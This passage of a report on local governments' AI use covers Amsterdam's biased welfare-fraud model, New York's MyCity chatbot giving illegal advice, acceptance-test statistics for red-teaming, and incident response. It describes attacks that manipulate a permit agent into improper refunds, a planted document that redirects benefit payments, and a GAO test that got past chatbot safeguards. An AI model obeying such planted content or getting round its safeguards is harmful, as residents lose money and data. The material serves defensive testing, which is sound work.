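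Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check. The model used only 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

In early tests, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which removed most of this difference. In 2023, the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

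In the pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations, though it was meant to reduce them, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023 after spending about €500,000.

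One likely reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the training cases were labeled as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias.

Fairness is also hard to define. The first version flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of Dutch ones, which suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch had done nothing to justify it, which suggests bias against the Dutch. When the true rate of problems differs between two groups, a model that makes errors generally can't equalize both measures. Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of each group that it wrongly investigated.

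Stopping the pilot didn't end the unfairness, because the city's caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Some people involved think Amsterdam should have kept improving the model. An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the model from the start. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

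For a small city, the council's argument seems stronger. The invented city could test its document checks on a few hundred closed cases, but it couldn't gather enough data to tell whether a model treats a dozen groups of people fairly. Document checks also examine the claim rather than the type of person making it. An applicant can explain why two account numbers differ, but can't change how many addresses they have lived at. Document checks may also be biased, for example against people whose names have several spellings, so the city still has to compare error rates between groups.

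### What reviewers and appeals have to provide

Other cities could copy the way Amsterdam's pilot divided the work of handling flags. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flag deserved an investigation, a second investigated, and a third made the decision. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too much.

A reviewer in the invented city needs the original documents and a specific reason for the flag, such as "the account number on page 1 differs from page 3", because they can't check a bare score of 0.7. They also need the authority to clear an applicant without a supervisor's approval, and enough time to review each flag in full. With two checks, the city would have about three flags a week to review, compared with about 18 from the detector alone.

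An applicant needs at least the following:

- A notice in a language they read, by mail as well as online, that names the apparent problem and the evidence for it.
- A realistic deadline to answer, and a person to call.
- No penalty, debt collection or fraud label until a person has decided the case.
- An appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision.

Detailed reasons could help fraudsters improve their next attempt. The city can limit this by explaining the mismatch without revealing how many points it was worth. It still has to accept some risk, because an honest applicant can't correct an error they don't know about.

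Even a delay can hurt honest applicants when rent is due. The city could pay urgent claims up to a fixed amount while it checks them, and treat any loss as a cost of the program. If it paid $640 to every applicant who failed both checks in the earlier example, it would spend about $46,000 on the 72 fraudulent applications so that 25 honest families got their money on time. Many cities would find that too expensive, and could instead promise to decide urgent claims within one working day.

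A right of appeal is necessary, but it may not make the system popular. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly. A successful appeal must also correct the city's records. If a reversed accusation stays on file as fraud, it may count against the applicant next year, and a future model trained on past cases will learn the mistake too.

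## Testing before launch, monitoring and repair

A city's refund limits, filters and fraud checks can contain mistakes, and it is better to find them before a resident loses a payment. The city can look for them with an acceptance test, which is a set of trials that a system must pass before launch. New York City ran a public chatbot for more than two years, but its own auditors were not convinced that anyone had tested it properly.

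### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York launched the chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it encouraged people to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

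The chatbot gave these answers without being attacked. If a few city inspectors had tested it with 50 questions about the rules they enforce, they would probably have found some of the errors in a day. The city added disclaimers and improved some answers, but it also seems to have limited which questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025, the city extended the chatbot to general city services.

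The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) covers the chatbot as part of MyCity, a service portal that had cost more than $100 million. Auditors asked the chatbot the same question about restaurant trash twice. They were told the first time that it had no information, and got a detailed answer the second time. The chatbot could suggest summer programs for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", which could put people who speak English as a second language at a disadvantage. The city's technology office had itself examined 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them.

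The technology office disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations. It said the chatbot was more than 95% accurate every week and invented almost nothing. The auditors replied that the office had left some questions out of its calculation. With every question counted, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%.

The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative, while the technology office reported that about 2.25% of all responses were rated negatively. Both figures seem to come from the same 50 ratings. As with Boston's search tool, feedback doesn't measure accuracy, and annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

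The auditors and the office also disagreed about how quickly the system had to answer. The auditors applied a 5-second limit, but the office said it should be 50 seconds. One in ten answers about city services took longer than 12 to 16 seconds, depending on the test. An acceptance test can prevent this kind of dispute because the city and its supplier agree on the pass marks before anyone sees the results.

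The auditors recommended red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The technology office said it already did this, but gave the auditors only a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary had too little detail to show whether the testers had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4. A spokesperson said the idea to remove it came from a member of Mamdani's transition team who had read the newsrooms' reporting.

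### Fort Worth's audit of staff use

In Texas, the City of Fort Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026) examined the city's AI policy and how employees used AI. Of the 27 departments surveyed, 18 said they used AI, 5 said they didn't and 4 didn't respond. Auditors also interviewed employees and watched some of them work. They found no violations of the policy, although the 2023 version was still available to staff two months after the city had replaced it.

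The audit was a useful check on employees, but the auditors didn't try to manipulate any of the tools. They also acknowledged that AI use is hard to track because the output can look like a person's work. A city that wants to know whether its AI resists attack needs a separate test. Fort Worth would do better to start with the AI platform that handles 911 calls than with the tools that draft memos. The survey can also help the city plan for outages, since 17 of the 18 departments that used AI listed ChatGPT.

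### Designing an acceptance test

The official first lists the harms that count, describing each as an event that someone can check. For example, anyone with access to the payment records can check whether a refund went to the wrong card, but "the agent misbehaves" is too vague. Testers should record both what the model tried to do and what actually happened. If the invented city's permit agent requests 12 improper refunds in 300 attacks and the API blocks them all, the city loses no money, but it learns that 4% of the attacks manipulated the model and that only the API prevented the refunds.

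Testers should also send forbidden requests to the API without going through the model. For example, they could request a refund for an application that nobody has withdrawn, or send two requests at the same instant to see whether both get past the hourly limit. Ordinary software usually treats identical requests the same way, so a few trials of each rule are enough, except where a fault could depend on timing.

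The model needs more trials, with four kinds of material:

- **Known attacks:** These are quick to run, but the supplier may have trained the model on them.
- **Local attacks:** Testers write these for the city's own forms, emails and web pages. They should include false facts as well as commands.
- **Adaptive attacks:** Testers adjust these after each failure, because fixed attacks alone can make a weak filter look excellent, as in the AutoDojo tests.
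- **Ordinary cases:** Closed applications and real questions show how often the system makes mistakes or refuses legitimate requests. Some should have spelling mistakes or be in other languages.

The city should run the attacks on a copy of the service with invented residents and a fake payment system. It also needs the supplier's written permission, or the supplier might mistake the test for a real attack and suspend the account.

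The people who run the adaptive tests shouldn't be the people who built the service. Two outside testers, each working a 40-hour week at a hypothetical $150 an hour, would cost $12,000. Cities that use the same product could share the cost of testing its model, but each city would still have to test its own permissions and documents.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers attack a service 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is

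(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If about 300 independent attack attempts all fail, the city can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. A higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.

| Independent attempts | Successes | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
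|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A 1% success rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63% over 100 independent tries and about 10% over 10. Suspending a conversation after repeated blocked attempts therefore helps, although an attacker may be able to start a new one.

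Requiring zero successful attacks will sometimes fail a good system. Even if attacks succeed only 0.1% of the time, there is a 26% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will succeed. After a failure, the city should have the weakness fixed and test again with new attacks, keeping a record of every test. Otherwise, a supplier could repeat the test until its system passed. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, a system has a 5% chance of passing one test but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five.

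One successful attack proves that a defense can fail, but it is little evidence of how often. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had bypassed the safeguards of four chatbots and obtained dangerous plans. They tested each chatbot on only one scenario. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, quotes the office's technology director as saying this wasn't "a statistically significant sample". OpenAI and Google said the tests used older models, so a city should record the model version and date with every result.

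### When attempts aren't independent

These calculations assume independent attempts, but testers often repeat the same attack. If they try 30 wordings 10 times each, and each wording either always works or never does, they have made only 30 independent attempts. If none works, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

Real repeats usually fall in between. If the results of repeated attempts have a correlation of ρ, ten repeats count as 10 ÷ (1 + 9ρ) independent attempts, by the same formula Kohli used for models' votes. With ρ = 0.5, ten repeats count as about 1.8 independent attempts, so the 300 attempts count as about 55 and the limit is about 5%. Testing a new wording therefore adds more information than repeating an old one.

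An attacker's tries aren't independent either. Someone who learns from each failure may have a better chance than the 63% calculated above, and someone who keeps sending the same failed attack may be no more likely to succeed on the hundredth try than on the first. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the testers used only typed text, for example, their 300 failed attacks are very weak evidence about instructions hidden in an image.

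### Pass marks for the four services

The invented city could set these pass marks:

| Service | Harm that counts | Attack test | Ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident chatbot | Illegal advice or a false phone number | 300 attempts, at most 3 successes | 200 questions, at least 190 right, no illegal advice |
| Permit intake | A refund or record change that breaks the rules | 300 attempts, none gets through | 100 closed applications, no more errors than staff make |
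| Benefit intake | A false payment detail that reaches a caseworker without a warning, or another applicant's data | 600 attempts, none gets through | 200 closed applications, no more errors than caseworkers make |
| Staff assistant | City files sent to an outsider | 300 attempts, none gets through | 50 common tasks, at least 45 completed |

The chatbot has a looser limit on the attack success rate because it can't change anything. Benefit intake has the strictest limit. With 75 attacks a year, as in the earlier example, a 0.5% success rate would mean about one successful attack every two and a half years.

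Getting 190 of 200 questions right is consistent with a true accuracy between 91% and 97%. Even at 95%, the chatbot would give 20 wrong answers a day, so testers have to examine the errors. A wrong library opening time is a nuisance, but telling a landlord to break the law could lead to a family losing its home. Asking some questions twice, in different words, would also reveal the inconsistency that New York's auditors found.

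### Logs and weekly checks

After launch, staff need enough information to work out why something went wrong. Each request should have a number that links these details:

- The time, and who or what made the request
- The versions of the model and its instructions
- The documents and passages the model read
- Every tool call, and whether the API allowed it
- The answer, and who approved any action

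If the logs don't record the model version, staff can't tell whether an update caused a new kind of mistake. But the logs may contain residents' pay slips, so the city has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them. Public records law may also apply. Fort Worth warns employees in its policy that everything they enter into an AI system may be subject to the state's public information act.

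Someone who knows the rules should also check a random sample of answers. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are seriously wrong, a weekly sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and four weekly samples together have a 98% chance. Random checks also cover questions where the user never pressed a feedback button, which were about 97% of the questions in New York.

### Changes that call for a new test

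A test result applies to the system as it was on that day. The invented city could use this list to decide what to test again:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or supplier | Everything |
| New instructions or filter settings | Local attacks and ordinary cases |
| New tool or permission | Every rule for that tool, and adaptive attacks on it |
| New document source, file type or language | Attacks placed there, and ordinary cases that use it |
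| Update to the gateway or connecting software | Forbidden requests and 20 ordinary cases |
| An incident or a newly published attack | The same attack in new wordings |
| A year without any of these | Everything, because attackers' methods improve |

The supplier may change the model without telling the city. Asking it the same 20 questions every morning could reveal a large change, though the answers will vary slightly even if the model stays the same. The questions should include a few that the model ought to refuse, since an update could weaken its resistance to attack without affecting its ordinary answers.

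### Responding to an attack

Suppose a caseworker in the invented city notices on a Tuesday that payments for two unrelated families are going to the same bank account, which isn't on either family's form. The city could respond like this:

1. **Switch off the AI.** A supervisor cuts benefit intake's access to the AI platform and holds all unpaid payments. Caseworkers take over, as they have practiced in outage drills. Supervisors shouldn't need the technology office's approval, because an unnecessary switch-off costs only a few hours of manual work.
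2. **Save the evidence.** Staff copy the logs and the suspicious files before anyone restarts or deletes anything.
3. **Replace the keys.** The technology office cancels every key the service used or could have read, and issues new ones. If there are signs of theft, it cancels the old keys first, even if other services stop for a while.
4. **Look for planted documents.** The logs show that both payments relied on a false landlord notice that someone had added to a shared folder on Monday of the previous week. Staff remove it from the folder, the search index and saved conversations, then check other files that changed around the same time.
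5. **Find everyone affected.** The service has processed about 420 applications in those seven working days. A program compares the account number in each prepared payment with the one on the official form. If money has gone out, the city calls its bank immediately.
6. **Tell residents.** A caseworker phones the families whose rent is at risk, and the city pays their landlords without waiting to recover the money.
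7. **Repair and retest.** The city stops the service from taking account numbers from that folder. It then repeats the attack in new wordings before it reconnects the platform.

If the attacker may have seen personal data, the city also has to send a formal notice. Every US state has a law on this, but the deadlines and details differ, so the city attorney should prepare a draft in advance. The notice should explain what happened, which information was involved and what residents should do. It should give a phone number that residents can also find on the city's website.

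People who got false information from the chatbot are harder to reach because many of them never gave a name. The city can post a correction where they got the answer and keep it there for several months. New York replaced its chatbot with a page saying that the "beta test has ended" and sending visitors to the main city website. Someone who had followed the chatbot's advice on tips would not have learned from that message that the advice was wrong.

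### Patching quickly or carefully

Cities also have to repair the ordinary software around their AI, and there is much more to repair than before. By November 13, researchers had recorded 100,222 software flaws in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to a count Lichtenberg cites from the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft alone fixed 1,474 flaws in its October release and 1,094 in November's.

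The longer a city takes to install a fix, the more time attackers have to use the flaw. But hurried fixes can break things. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a company that tests security by attacking systems, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into important systems within hours, without full testing, and that this "speed and scale of change is itself a source of failure".

Several major outages that month strengthened this argument. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked an outage on the National Security Agency's classified network to patching. The next day, he told a House committee that the failures at Microsoft, the aviation regulator, banks and the agency were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". They could still share an underlying cause if many organizations were rushing to fix newly discovered flaws. That explanation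 doesn't fit Microsoft's outage well, though, because the faulty update was months old.

A rough calculation can help a city decide how long to test a patch before installing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $2,000, and a week of testing would cut that chance to 0.5%. Testing then saves $30 on average. If a break-in would cost $200,000, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700. By this reasoning, a city should probably be quick to patch anything that attackers are already exploiting or can easily reach from the internet, and it can probably wait to patch a program that only a few employees can reach.

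A bad patch may cost far more than $2,000 on equipment whose failure could hurt someone, such as a dispatch computer. The dispatch center might therefore disconnect the vulnerable part from the internet while it tests the fix.

The invented city could also take a middle course between patching everything at once and waiting a week. It could install an urgent patch on its test copy, run 20 ordinary cases, then update one server and watch it for an hour before updating the rest. It should keep the previous version ready in case it needs to go back. Among the city's AI software, this approach applies mainly to its own gateway and document reader.

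### A town with two IT employees

A small town may have two people for all its technology, including the phones and printers. They can't run adaptive attacks or watch the logs at night, so the town should start with AI that can't do much damage, such as a chatbot that only looks things up. It could divide the remaining work like this:

| Task | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Attack test before launch | An outside tester, shared with the county or nearby towns |
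| Ordinary test questions | Clerks and inspectors who know the rules |
| Weekly sample of answers | A clerk, for about an hour |
| Keys, logs and the off switch | The two IT employees |
| Monitoring at night | The state, a shared center or a hired company |
| Investigating a break-in | A company chosen in advance, perhaps through the town's insurer |

The town should also ask its supplier for detailed results from the supplier's own attack tests. A town that hires outside help still has to supervise it. In Louisiana, a fire district is suing its cybersecurity firm after hackers got into the district's network and waited there to attack later, according to GovTech's *Louisiana Fire District Sues Cybersecurity Firm After Hack* (2026). A town's contract with a security firm should specify which systems the firm monitors, during which hours, and how quickly it must report a problem.

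### Shared help and federal grants

For more than 20 years, local governments could get free help from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), part of the Center for Internet Security. The MS-ISAC warns members about attacks on other governments, monitors their systems and helps after a break-in. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, cut about half of the MS-ISAC's budget in March 2025, and the rest of the center's federal money ended that September, according to NACo's *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The MS-ISAC now charges for membership.

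By mid-June 2026, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) had 5,618 member organizations, down from 18,574. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and that its departure affected nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky decided membership wasn't worth the price. Leaving can also make cyber insurance harder to afford, because insurers consider whether a government belongs to such a group.

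A town should first check whether its state pays for everyone's membership, as 16 states did by November. If it doesn't, a town with an annual budget below $25 million can get its first year free through a waiver described in Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). But only 254 of the 1,592 members with budgets below that limit were getting free or discounted membership in June, so a town should ask what it will pay in the second year.

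The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ* lists some help that is still free without membership: secure settings for common software, security advisories that typically appear within 72 hours of going to members, and threat reports that arrive about two weeks late, which is a long delay during an active attack. The listed services mostly protect networks and computers, so even a member would need someone else to test its chatbot.

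Other shared services are newer. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security and OpenAI announced a pilot in which AI helps state and local governments find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that many local governments have fewer than five security employees, so help setting priorities could save them a lot of time. The Water Watch Center, which serves water utilities, opened in August after cyberattacks linked to Iran. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 water systems had contacted the center by late November.

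CISA also offers local governments free tools and advice, but it has lost nearly a third of its staff. Starks (2026) reports in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that the agency wants to hire again.

The main federal funding source, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, expired in September 2025. Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, then let it lapse again (MeriTalk). The House had advanced a bill to fund it through 2033, but the bill stalled in the Senate (Quinlan, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, 2026). In June, state and local associations asked for $300 million for one year. In November, technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026). Bennie Thompson, who is expected to lead the House Homeland Security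 Committee after the Democrats' election victory, plans to extend the program.

A town may still benefit from earlier grants if its state has money left. States had to pass at least 80% of each grant to local governments. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* explains that FEMA, the federal emergency agency, had barred the use of this money for membership fees that included technical services. The center's later announcement, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, says that grants can now pay for MS-ISAC membership.

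The last round of FEMA's State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program provided only $91.75 million nationwide, and applicants had to cover 40% of the cost, or 30% for joint projects, according to FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2025 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Key Changes*. If those rules return and towns have to pay the local share, a $50,000 testing project would cost one town $20,000. Five towns that applied for it together through their state could split the 30% share and pay $3,000 each.
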